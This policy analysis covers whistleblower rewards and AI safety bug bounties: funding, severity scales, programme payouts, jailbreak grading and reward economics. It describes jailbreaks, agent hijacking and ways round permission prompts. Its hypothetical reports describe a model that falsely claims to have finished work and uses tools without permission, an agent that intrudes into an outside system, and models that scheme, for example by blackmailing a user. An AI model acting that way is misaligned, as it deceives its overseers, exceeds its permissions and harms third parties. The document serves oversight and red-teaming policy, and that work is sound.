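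A national AI scheme could have a similar problem if the government was one of the developer's biggest customers, or saw the company as essential to competing with another country. The legislature could reduce this risk by funding the scheme several years in advance and giving the decisions to a body that doesn't buy or promote AI.

#### Pooled penalties

A regulator could instead pay rewards from a pool of fines, as it might for a guaranteed minimum reward. The legislature would not need to vote on the fund every year. But the regulator would have a financial reason to choose a fine over a more useful remedy, such as an order to withdraw a model. The fund would also run low if developers obeyed the law, even though employees might still have important dangers to report.

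#### Industry levy

A compulsory levy would make the companies that create the danger pay for the reports. Officials could base it on something they can measure, such as each developer's spending on training models. It should not depend on how many reports concern a developer, because that would give the developer another reason to dispute each one.

A few very large developers would provide most of the money, so they might demand a say in how the scheme works. The legislature should refuse, and should also stop them from withholding payment while they contest a report.

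Beijing's July 2026 draft encourages online platforms and trade associations to set up reward funds. Voluntary funds may be useful against counterfeit goods, which honest sellers want removed. They would be much less reliable for AI, because a developer could withdraw its money just when an employee had something serious to report about the company.

#### Donors

A charity could start paying rewards without a new law, and could reward reports of dangers that are legal. But it couldn't force a developer to hand over documents, so many reports would be hard to confirm. Employees would also take a greater legal risk, because the federal protection for giving trade secrets to the government in confidence doesn't cover giving them to a charity.

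Donors may have interests of their own. One might hold shares in a rival developer, and another might care much more about cyberattacks than biological weapons. Donors could give the money upfront and let independent trustees decide the claims, but employees would still need to trust the trustees.

A permanent scheme would probably work best with a government budget fixed for several years and a levy to repay the cost. The whistleblower could then be paid without waiting for the levy, even if a developer challenged it in court.

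### A four-level scale for AI reports

The sample scale below grades a report by the danger at the time the employee makes it. To earn a reward, the employee would have to report one of the listed findings discussed earlier, such as a release after a failed evaluation, and officials would have to confirm it. The sums are only for illustration, because the amount needed to persuade an AI researcher to come forward is a separate calculation.

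| Level | Danger | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A required safeguard is missing or a safety record is false, but outsiders are not yet exposed | A developer skips a required test on an unreleased model | $10,000 |
| 2 | Outsiders have suffered limited harm or are exposed to it | An agent enters an outside system but takes no sensitive data | $50,000 |
| 3 | A model could seriously harm many people, but effective safeguards make this unlikely | A developer hides a powerful attack capability in a well-guarded model | $250,000 |
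| 4 | A model could cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards are weak or missing | A developer releases such a model with safeguards that are easy to get round | $1 million |

For Level 4, officials could use SB 53's figures for deaths, injuries and damage without its list of causes, which would exclude any disaster caused in another way. The levels should not refer to the developer's own thresholds either, because the developer can change them.

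Report C belongs at Level 2, because the agent broke into an outside system but apparently didn't reach patient records. The reward would be $50,000, or $100,000 with a bonus like Shanxi's for reporting within a week. The report would move up to Level 3 if the developer had left the agent able to break into hospitals or other critical systems, with only some of its safeguards working.

Report A is harder to place. The released model sometimes misreports its work and uses tools without permission. This exposes its users to at least limited harm, which is enough for Level 2. If the model is also very good at cyberattacks, it could do serious damage when it goes beyond its instructions, and Level 3 would be more appropriate. GPT-6.1 Astra, the real model behind Report A, succeeded a model that OpenAI had already placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. But an employee who had seen only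 the failed alignment tests might not know about the cyber results, and then couldn't tell whether to expect $50,000 or $250,000.

Report B is at Level 3 if the developer has kept the model inside the company behind strong safeguards. If outsiders could easily steal it, or if it could get out of the company's control, the report would be at Level 4 and the reward would be four times as large. Under Chongqing's price list, the reward would be the same in both situations. The severity scale would give the employee a reason to send evidence about the safeguards as well as the capability, which is what officials would most need to know.

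The large gaps between levels will cause disputes. Officials could offer more levels with smaller steps, but they would have to make finer judgments about dangers that nobody can measure precisely. A simpler solution is to promise the lower of two plausible levels and let an independent panel raise the award. The employee would know the minimum in advance, and the agency wouldn't have to pay the higher sum whenever the evidence was unclear.

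### What 40 reports would cost

Suppose officials confirm 40 reports in a year, each about a different matter, and half of them are at Level 1.

| Level | Reports | Reward for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| 2 | 12 | $50,000 | $600,000 |
| 3 | 6 | $250,000 | $1.5 million |
| 4 | 2 | $1 million | $2 million |
| All | 40 | | $4.3 million |

The eight reports at Levels 3 and 4 account for $3.5 million, or about 81 percent of the cost. If officials moved three of the Level 3 reports up to Level 4, the total cost would rise to $6.55 million. Another 20 reports at Level 1 would add only $200,000. The agency therefore needs a reserve for the top level, and the number of small claims is a much smaller concern.

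Even $6.55 million is less than the $8.3 million a year that the Treasury would spend on the fraud programme if it spread its $25 million evenly over three years. If five developers shared the original $4.3 million equally through a levy, each would pay $860,000.

The agency would also have to check the reports it couldn't confirm. If it confirmed one report in 10, it would have to review 400 to find the 40. At an assumed average of $5,000 each, the reviews would cost $2 million, nearly half as much as the rewards. That average may well be too low, because a Level 4 report could require specialists to test the model.

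## Pay outside testers for demonstrated flaws

An agency would spend less on checking reports if people had to demonstrate the problems they reported. Companies already require this of outside testers in bug bounty programs. The tester has to show how a flaw works, but the company pays even if nobody has ever used it to steal or break anything.

### How a company prices a flaw

The company first publishes a scope, which lists the products people may test, the kinds of flaw it will pay for and the methods it forbids. A tester who finds a flaw reports it, often through a platform such as HackerOne, which runs bounties for many companies. The company's staff try to reproduce the flaw by following the tester's steps. If they succeed, they grade its severity, pay the tester accordingly and work on a fix. The tester may later get permission to publish the details.

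Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a bounty for ordinary security flaws in its software. Under its May 2026 rules, the tester does much of the checking and must supply a working demonstration. Anthropic pays only if it can reproduce the flaw from the report. If two people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only the first, and it pays a single bounty for several flaws with one underlying cause. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. The tester must keep the flaw secret until Anthropic gives written permission to disclose it.

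When a flaw has caused no loss, the company bases the payment on what the flaw could do and which product it is in. Google pays more for a flaw in its search engine than for one in NotebookLM, a less important product, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It also pays most for flaws that make an AI system take harmful actions or leak sensitive data. These criteria measure danger crudely, but they let a tester look up the likely payment in advance. The company benefits too, because a bounty usually costs far less than the attack it might prevent.

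### From software to AI models

In 2020, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed "bias and safety bounties" for AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Twitter tried the idea in 2021 with a contest for outsiders to find bias in its photo-cropping algorithm. A biased crop rarely causes a measurable financial loss, so the contest was a fair test of whether a company would pay people to report such harms.

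OpenAI's first attempt, a 2022 contest for feedback on harmful or otherwise problematic answers from ChatGPT, was less encouraging. It received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studied AI bounties in 2023, reports one researcher's view that none of the entries taught OpenAI's staff anything valuable. The researcher mostly blamed the contest's design and suggested that future contests ask each entrant for several examples of the same problem.

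Rethink Priorities still thought bounties were worth a trial, and it described three ways to run one:

- an independent organisation or a government defines dangerous behaviour and pays anyone who can get a publicly available model to show it, with prizes of up to $1 million;
- a developer appoints experts to judge which discoveries deserve a prize, of up to $10,000;
- a developer invites trusted testers to examine a private system, with prizes of up to $100,000.

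It preferred the independent version and expected a well-resourced trial to cost up to $500,000 and take four months of staff time. One top prize would cost twice that amount, so the organiser would need a reserve or a lower maximum prize.

Developers' own safety bounties have concentrated on agents that a third party can hijack or that otherwise act harmfully, and on jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so it is much more dangerous than one that unlocks a single answer.

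Rewards for universal jailbreaks have risen quickly. In July 2024, OpenAI still told testers that its main bounty would pay nothing for problems with its models. By August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions with one prompt. The company doubled its top reward to $50,000 in July 2026. Anthropic started at $15,000 in August 2024 and offered $25,000 in May 2025 for jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard.

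### What developers offer now

OpenAI's *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (2026) offers rewards for reports of harmful actions by agents, leaks of the company's secrets and ways to bypass its account controls. The program pays up to $7,500, according to Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. It excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI's *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) offers rewards for universal jailbreaks that defeat a biosafety challenge.

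Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also focuses on biology. It pays more when the model's harmful answers are more detailed and accurate. Google has a single programme for flaws in its AI products. The top base reward is $20,000, and multipliers can raise it to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

| Programme | What it covers | Maximum | Who can take part |
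|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Harmful acts by agents, leaked company secrets, account abuse | $7,500 | Anyone |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, cyber | Possible jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | None announced | Security researchers |
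| Google, AI products | Harmful actions, data leaks, help with phishing, model theft | $30,000 | Anyone |

The two biology programmes pay the most and are the most secretive. Anthropic lets participants reveal that its programme exists and that they belong to it. They need express permission to disclose a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it, or to describe the safeguards or models they tested.

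Anthropic takes a different approach to flaws it finds in other people's software. From January 2027, it will generally publish serious ones 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). One reasonable argument for the difference is that people who use faulty software can protect themselves once they know about the flaw, while a published jailbreak for biological weapons would mainly help those who want to build one. But Anthropic shortened the deadline because when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Jailbreaks may also become easier to rediscover, in which case keeping them secret would protect the public for less time.

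### What they have paid

Developers publish much less about what they have paid than about the maximum rewards they offer. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by the time it launched the current programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams in an earlier contest with eight levels of safeguards, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants. Rethink Priorities found that traditional bug bounties attract about one participant for every $50 in prizes. At that rate, the contest would have attracted about 1,100 people. But this is only one contest, and testing a new kind of safeguard may require rarer skills.

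OpenAI's safety bounty had paid only six rewards when the Effective Altruism Forum post appeared, and rewards over the previous three months averaged $250, the minimum. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Too few testers may also have known about the bounty, or OpenAI may have been strict about what it accepted. The author dates the programme from July 2025, but OpenAI announced its public launch in March 2026. Six rewards would be less disappointing over a few months than over most of a year.

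High maximum rewards can also mislead testers about what they will earn. Suppose a specialist has a 5 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak worth $50,000 in 200 hours of work. The expected reward is $2,500, or $12.50 an hour. The real odds may be worse, because Anthropic reported that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding one. People may still take part for the challenge or to build a reputation, but a developer that wants steady work from experts would do better to pay for their time as well as their results.

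### Grading a flaw before anyone uses it

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a dispute in June 2026 that was largely about how serious a jailbreak was. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to demonstrate an attack. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

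Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had exposed only routine defensive work. These tests are relevant evidence, but Anthropic was defending its own product. An outside finding that it considered minor had kept two of its models off the market for more than two weeks.

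Anthropic then published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. These four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4.

If the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do, it goes straight to level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but it would score zero today because any scanner can find the flaw. A bounty based on this scale would therefore have to fix the date of the comparison, preferably as the day the tester submits the report. Otherwise a tester could lose money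 because a rival released a better model while the company was still deciding.

The scale would need another change before anyone used it to set rewards, and Anthropic has not said it will use it that way. A jailbreak scores lower for ease of discovery if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted tester has kept it confidential. That makes sense when a company is deciding how quickly to respond, but a bounty based on the same score would pay testers less for difficult work and discretion. A bounty could leave out ease of discovery and use the other three factors.

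### The three reports under a bounty

Outside testers have the best chance with Report A, which concerns a model released after a failed evaluation. A tester can give the model tasks and record when it claims to have finished work it hasn't done, or uses a tool without permission. These findings could qualify under OpenAI's safety bounty if the tester showed plausible and material harm. But the tester can demonstrate only the behaviour, because proof of the failed test and of the decision to release the model anyway is in the developer's files.

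The developer also knows about the fault already, which may rule out a payment. Google's first criteria for AI reports excluded issues the company knew about (Google, 2023). In May 2026 Anthropic warned testers that it was already working on a broader fix for certain ways around the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming tool, so it would probably close reports of them as duplicates. This is sensible for a company buying information, which has no reason to pay for what it knows. But a whistleblower is useful because they tell the public what the company already knows.

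Even a rejected claim could help a regulator. If the developer in Report A rejected a tester's claim because it already knew about the fault, its reply would show that it knew by the time it replied. The tester might not be free to publish the reply, but a regulator could require developers to keep all bounty correspondence and produce it on request.

Report B, the undisclosed capability, is harder for an outsider to discover. The company may not have released the model yet, and even after release, safeguards may hide the capability from ordinary users. A trusted tester with access to a private version might find it, but under terms like Anthropic's, the tester couldn't disclose it publicly without the company's consent and might worry about telling an official. An independent bounty for dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem, but only for models the public can use.

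Report C concerns a past event, the agent's intrusion into someone else's system. An outsider has no access to the agent's logs and can't safely recreate the event, because a second intrusion might also be a crime. The system's owner could offer its own bounty for finding the weakness that let the agent in. That would help fix the weakness, but it wouldn't reveal that an AI agent had already used it or that the developer had kept quiet.

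A bounty could still make an insider's report easier to confirm. In Report A, an outside tester might demonstrate the false claims of finished work, and an employee might supply the document proving that managers knew about them. An agency could pay the two separately because they provided different evidence.

### Criticisms and the developers' reasons

The Effective Altruism Forum post objects that the bounties are too narrow. OpenAI and Google pay for reports of many harmful acts by agents, but generally not for reports of jailbroken models giving out dangerous information. OpenAI and Anthropic limit their large jailbreak rewards to biology. The author wants every developer to reward reports of models giving substantial help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rewards would also cover harmful scheming by the model itself, such as an attempt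 to blackmail a user.

The post quotes OpenAI as excluding disallowed content because such problems are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". Programmers can often repair a software bug by changing a few lines, but a jailbreak may exploit something the model needs to be useful, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a similar distinction for its products in general, since a feature that people can abuse often needs extra protection rather than removal. Paying a bounty for every jailbreak could become an endless expense, which is a good reason to exclude trivial ones, such as those that make a model swear. It is a weak reason to exclude grave ones, because the harder a danger is to fix, the more the developer needs to know about it before deciding whether to keep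 the model on sale.

Another complaint concerns the requirement that attacks be reproducible. OpenAI requires an attack that hijacks a user's agent to work at least 50 percent of the time. The Forum post treats this as a rule for the whole programme, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to agent hijacking. The post also quotes a more flexible rule, under which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the tester can show that the result was not a fluke.

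Some minimum success rate is necessary, because AI models give varying answers and the company has to know whether its fix worked. But 50 percent is very high for a serious attack. An attack that works 5 percent of the time has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts. A tester could instead submit a record of every attempt, including the failures, and the company could weigh the success rate against the harm. For an attack that might empty a user's bank account, five successes in 100 attempts should earn some reward.

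Testers also have little way to check whether a company has treated them fairly. Anthropic decides by its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information to earn a reward, and it keeps its grading rubric internal. According to the post, OpenAI doesn't explain which reports it has accepted and why. Companies have some reason to be careful, since detailed examples could help attackers, but they could publish how many reports they received, how many they rejected on each ground and how much they paid without describing the attacks.

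A bounty may also buy testers' silence. Rethink Priorities points out that some testers would have published examples of dangerous behaviour without a bounty. If a developer pays them and requires secrecy, policymakers may see fewer examples.

### Independent payers

A government or charity could reduce this conflict of interest by defining the dangers and paying the testers itself. Rethink Priorities suggests that an organisation which already tests models for dangerous capabilities could run such a bounty and publish every submission that is safe to publish. The developer would no longer decide what counts as dangerous, and it would no longer have a financial reason to reject a claim.

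In practice, the organiser would still need the developer's permission to test the model intensively, and probably its technical help to confirm a difficult result. Rethink Priorities advises organisers to get the developer's agreement if they can, and to check the legal risks if they plan to test another company's model independently. A legislature could make the developer's cooperation a condition of releasing the most capable models.

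Testing itself may also become more dangerous. A tester trying to make a model design a weapon could end up with the design, and a stronger model would produce a better one. Rethink Priorities therefore recommends reviewing each year whether public testing is still safe, and it is unsure whether bounties will remain worthwhile as models improve. For the most dangerous subjects, an independent payer might have to use vetted testers too, but it could at least permit them to report their findings to a regulator.

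### Shared reports and legal safe harbour

A jailbreak that works on one developer's model may also work on another's. Anthropic lets testers in its public security bounty report similar flaws to other companies, but testers in its biology programme need permission to disclose a jailbreak elsewhere. A shared reporting centre could pass each report to every developer that might be affected.

Software companies already use outside coordinators. Anthropic plans to contact one if a program's maintainers don't answer its first report of a flaw within 15 days, down from 30, according to Help Net Security. For AI, a coordinator could also record when each developer received a report, which would help settle later arguments about what the developer knew. It should avoid storing working jailbreaks wherever possible, because a central collection would be very attractive to thieves.

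Some sharing has begun without such a centre. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to let officials test its new safeguards. But Anthropic still decides which jailbreaks are significant, and an outside tester who disagreed would need a way to report directly.

That tester would also need protection from lawsuits. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test a system in good faith and follow the rules. Anthropic makes this promise in its public security bounty, but it decides in its "sole determination" whether a tester qualifies. The promise covers only legal action by Anthropic, so a third party could still sue if a test damaged its system.

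A developer can offer a safe harbour without offering a bounty. In 2024, OpenAI protected good-faith research on problems with its models, even though it generally didn't pay for reports of them. An independent payer, such as a charity, could therefore provide the money, but the developer would still have to provide the legal protection, because a charity couldn't promise that the developer wouldn't sue.

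Legislators could make the protection more reliable by writing the conditions into law. They could borrow several from Anthropic's rules, which require testers to do no more than they need to prove a flaw and to keep none of the data they come across. A court would then decide whether a tester had met the conditions. Gitau and colleagues' proposal to protect outside evaluators would also help a tester who discovered that a developer had misreported a test.

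## Set the size of the reward

A tester who reports a flaw under a legal safe harbour mostly risks wasting time, so a bounty can be fairly small, but an employee who reports her own company may lose her career. A designer can estimate either what reward would make reporting worthwhile despite that loss, or how much it is worth to prevent the harm. The designer then has to check that the reward isn't so large that it creates new problems.

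### What an AI engineer could lose

*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative, puts the median total pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year. Equity makes up 44 to 57 percent of it. The figure comes from people who chose to report their own pay, so it may not be accurate even for Anthropic, but it gives a rough idea of how much an engineer could lose by reporting harm.

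A reward is large enough to persuade someone if:

**reward × chance of receiving it + value of doing right > expected loss**

The value of doing right is the money an employee would give up to follow her conscience. Suppose an engineer on the median pay thinks there is a 50 percent chance that reporting will cost her two years' pay, or $1,114,000. Her expected loss is $557,000. Leaving the value of doing right aside, the reward must be about $1.1 million to offset that loss if she has a 50 percent chance of receiving it, and about $5.6 million if she has a 10 percent chance.

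The 50 percent chance of losing her pay is an assumption, but it is consistent with what happened to well-known whistleblowers in other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that reporting harmed the person's career in 43 to 57 percent of cases. Two years may be too short, however, because the AI industry is small and its people gossip. A researcher known for reporting one developer may have trouble finding work at another.

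The chance of payment is even harder to estimate. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and rewarded 47 people, or one for every 530 tips. At those odds, the engineer would need a reward of nearly $300 million. But most tips to the SEC are unhelpful, and an engineer with an internal document that proves a listed finding would have a much better chance.

The table shows how the required reward changes if the law returns half of what she loses, or if doing the right thing is worth $300,000 to her.

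| Chance of receiving the reward | No help from law or conscience | Law returns half the loss | Doing right is worth $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | $619,000 | $309,000 | $286,000 |
| 50 percent | $1.11 million | $557,000 | $514,000 |
| 10 percent | $5.57 million | $2.79 million | $2.57 million |

If the agency promises $1.1 million and pays half the time, it spends about as much on average as if it promises $5.6 million and pays a tenth of the time. But most people dislike gambling with their careers, so the smaller, more reliable reward would probably persuade more of them to report. The agency would also face less public anger over individual payments.

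Better legal protection reduces the reward the agency has to offer. Ganz and Koch recommend doubling back pay for employees who suffer retaliation, and they want the law to state that back pay includes lost equity. They think courts would probably include equity already, but the statutes don't mention it. If a court doubled only the cash part of the Anthropic engineer's pay, she would get about $480,000 to $620,000 for each year out of work. That is roughly what she would have earned in cash and equity, so the doubling would leave her little or nothing extra for the risk.

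Some losses are difficult to repay. Many AI employees in the United States are foreigners whose right to stay depends on their jobs, and the guide recommends letting them remain temporarily while they pursue a retaliation claim. For some of them, being allowed to stay might matter more than another $500,000.

### How much conscience contributes

If most potential whistleblowers would give up a great deal to do the right thing, the agency can pay much less than these figures. Beri and Baker looked for evidence of motives in 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes researching each case and compared what whistleblowers said about themselves with other accounts.

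At least 87 percent of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least 33 percent seemed to have a grudge. Money played a part in 27 percent of cases, although only four people had used a legal process that could have paid them. Seventeen (57 percent) definitely suffered retaliation, and the share could be as high as 67 percent because the evidence on a few others was unclear.

The 87 percent doesn't show that rewards are unnecessary, because everyone in the sample reported successfully, usually without any prospect of a reward. The sample leaves out the people a reward is meant to persuade, such as an engineer who kept quiet because she couldn't afford to lose her job. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by looking at colleagues who had stayed silent, but they found too little information to publish. The retaliation figure may be too high, because newspapers are more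 likely to cover a whistleblower whom the company has fired. With only 30 cases, replacing a few could also have noticeably changed any of the percentages.

They recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of the sanction, similar to the 10 to 30 percent paid in American finance, or a higher percentage if sanctions are too low to give enough incentive. They base this mostly on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record, and much less on their own cases. The advice is reasonable for an offence with a large fine, but it doesn't help with Reports A and B, where there may be no sanction.

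Employees' motives for reporting matter for more than the size of the reward. *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) compares several psychological theories of why employees report and finds that the best policy depends on which theory is right. In general, the regulator should neither impose the maximum penalty nor pursue every complaint, even if pursuing one costs nothing.

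An employee who acts from conscience wants the danger stopped, so she will care a lot about whether the agency acts on her report. At least 40 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were discouraged because they did not trust anyone to act. Suppose the Anthropic engineer would give up $600,000 to be certain of stopping a dangerous release, but thinks the agency acts on only one good report in three. The chance of stopping the release is then worth $200,000 to her. With a 50 percent chance of payment, she needs a reward of about $714,000. If the agency acted on two good reports in three, she would need only $314,000. Hiring more investigators might therefore attract as many reports as doubling the reward, and the investigators would be useful in themselves.

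Someone with a grudge needs a smaller reward to come forward, because she may enjoy the damage that an investigation does to her employer. Her report may still be accurate. But if the agency publicly investigated every complaint, she could hurt the company even if the danger wasn't real, which is one reason not to pursue complaints automatically.

### What the harm is worth

The engineer's expected loss is about the same whether she reports a minor danger or a grave one. To decide whether a report is worth buying at that price, the agency needs to estimate the harm it would prevent.

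American agencies already put a dollar value on preventing deaths when they assess new regulations. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 prices. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central figure of $14.1 million for the Department of Health and Human Services.

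These figures reflect what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, not the price of a particular person's life. In an example from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), each of 100,000 people would pay $100 for a risk reduction that would prevent one death in the group that year. Together they would pay $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

To value a report, the agency can multiply the fall in the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths and by the value of a statistical life. Suppose a report reduces the risk of an accident with 50 deaths by one percentage point, from 3 percent to 2 percent. The calculation is:

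**0.01 × 50 × $14.2 million = $7.1 million**

Under California's SB 53, a risk starts to count as catastrophic at roughly 50 deaths. The table shows what happens if the estimated probability is wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, or if the agency uses a lower value for each life.

| Fall in the risk of 50 deaths | At $14.2 million per life | At $7 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $710,000 | $350,000 |
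| 1 percentage point | $7.1 million | $3.5 million |
| 10 percentage points | $71 million | $35 million |

The value per life is in dispute. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew guidance that had valued children's lives at twice those of adults. It cited a review of labour, product and housing markets that found a median US value of about $7 million per life. This disagreement halves the reward, while uncertainty about the probability can change it a hundredfold.

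A car safety agency can look at how often a similar defect caused a crash, but nobody has comparable records for an AI model that helps someone attack a power grid. An agency rewarding a report about such a model would also have to guess whether the developer would have fixed the problem anyway, or whether another employee would have reported it a month later. Two competent experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about how much harm the report prevented, and the employee wouldn't know which of them would judge it.

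For larger disasters, the formula produces amounts that no government would pay. A one-percentage-point fall in the risk of a million deaths is worth $142 billion. The amount could also fall to zero for political reasons if the law tied it to an agency's current practice. Resources for the Future's *Trump's EPA Rollbacks Will Reverberate for 'Decades'* (2026) quotes an economist as saying that in January the EPA began counting the health benefits of cutting two air pollutants as zero.

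#### Use the calculation to check the reward

The value of the harm avoided is the most a government should be willing to spend on a report, including the cost of investigating it, but it is too much to pay if a smaller reward would be enough. For example, if an engineer would come forward for an expected payment of $557,000, paying her $7.1 million would waste most of the money.

A more useful question is how much a report must reduce the risk to justify its cost. If each life is valued at $14.2 million, saving 50 lives is worth $710 million. An expected payment of $557,000 is therefore worthwhile if the report reduces the risk of 50 deaths by at least about 0.08 percentage points, or one chance in 1,300.

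However, some people would have reported without the money. If only one in four of the people the agency paid had needed a reward to come forward, each additional report would cost about $2.2 million. Each additional report would then have to reduce the risk by about 0.3 percentage points. Officials would still be guessing, but only about whether the reduction was larger or smaller than that.

Report B, the undisclosed capability, could pass this test if outsiders might steal a model that can attack hospitals or power stations. Report A could pass if the released model had similar abilities and tended to exceed its instructions. Report C probably fails, because the agent copied aggregated health statistics and nobody's life was obviously in danger. But the employee would risk her career just as much, so a reward based on the harm would not cover her expected loss.

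### Pay enough to deter the developer

Rewards can also discourage a company from breaking the law. In *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017), Yehonatan Givati, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, models the lowest reward that would do this. The amount depends on how much the offender gains compared with the sanction, how much the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting, and how likely a report is to succeed.

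In a simplified example, a developer would gain $5 million by skipping a legally required test, and the fine is $20 million. Skipping the test makes financial sense unless the chance of a successful report is more than 25 percent. If the fine is only $10 million, the chance must be more than 50 percent. To reach 50 percent, the government has to offer a larger reward, because it has to persuade employees who are more reluctant to report.

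Because the law often sets lower fines for less serious offences, Givati's approach may require larger rewards for reporting them, whereas a severity scale gives smaller ones. The approaches differ because Givati wants to deter every offence as cheaply as possible, while a severity scale is meant to bring in the most important information. For AI, it would usually be better to raise a low fine than to offer large rewards for reports of minor offences.

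With a fine of $1 million, no reward could deter the developer in the example, because it would still be $4 million better off even if someone was certain to report it. The model applies only where a successful report leads to a sanction. Without one, a report might still hurt the developer if an official delays the release or customers leave. But if the developer expects neither, a reward can only help the government find out about the danger.

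The personal cost matters in much the same way as in the Anthropic calculation. Givati suggests that a young employee at a start-up may need more than an older one about to retire from a car company with the same information. He also objects that the official rules for setting IRS and SEC rewards ignore all his factors. This is a little unfair to the SEC, which can raise a percentage for unusual personal hardship. Setting every reward by personal cost would be difficult anyway, because the agency would have to predict each person's career. It would also give a highly paid executive more than an assistant for the same document. It would be simpler to base the amount on a typical employee likely to have the evidence, and leave individual losses to the courts.

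False reports weaken deterrence. Suppose a developer that obeys the law still has a 5 percent chance of being fined $20 million because of a false report. Obeying the law now costs it an expected $1 million in fines, so the chance of a successful true report has to rise from 25 to 30 percent to deter it from breaking the law. Givati argues that a larger reward can achieve this because it increases true reports more than false ones.

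Givati's earlier article, *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016), found that the best reward does not consistently rise or fall as either the personal cost of reporting or the risk of a false report increases. Presumably, beyond some point, deterring the offence costs more than it is worth. Beri and Baker cite the article for the claim that the best reward increases with the personal cost, but omit that this is not always so. High pay in AI is a good reason to consider larger rewards, but not necessarily to keep raising them as pay rises. According to Beri and Baker, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which no sensible scheme could match.

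In the 2016 model, rewards also work better than employing investigators when the risk of a false report is small. This supports paying for reports that a document can prove, such as a test result missing from a required summary, more than it supports large rewards for an employee's opinion that a model is dangerous. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, a working paper with another economic model, similarly concludes that severe retaliation calls for larger rewards, but also for tougher sanctions on fraudulent reports and for accurate courts.

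### Keep the reward below the penalty

The usual upper limit on a reward is the size of the sanction, because a larger reward could make it profitable to stage an offence. But if the reward is smaller than the sanction, the offender and a potential informant can both gain from a bribe. Suppose a developer would be fined $20 million for an offence and an employee would receive $4 million for reporting it. If the developer pays her $10 million to keep quiet, they are both better off.

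*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) considers how to stop the people who enforce the law from taking bribes. According to *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974), the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed that private individuals and firms should catch offenders, take them to court and keep the whole fine. An enforcer who would receive $20 million for a successful case has no reason to accept a smaller bribe to drop it. The fine-insured bounty is a more recent version of the same idea.

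Landes and Posner replied that this would lead to too much enforcement. Suppose an offence does $1 million of harm and the government catches one offender in 10. It might set the fine at $10 million, so that the expected penalty equals the harm. Private enforcers who kept the whole fine would be willing to spend almost $10 million to catch someone who had done $1 million of harm. The high fine, which was meant to let the government spend less on enforcement, would lead private enforcers to spend more.

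The original proposal would also work badly for employees, because an enforcer who lost in court would have to pay the defendant's legal costs. An engineer who honestly reported a large developer but couldn't prove the claim could go bankrupt. A modern scheme avoids this by leaving the court case to the agency.

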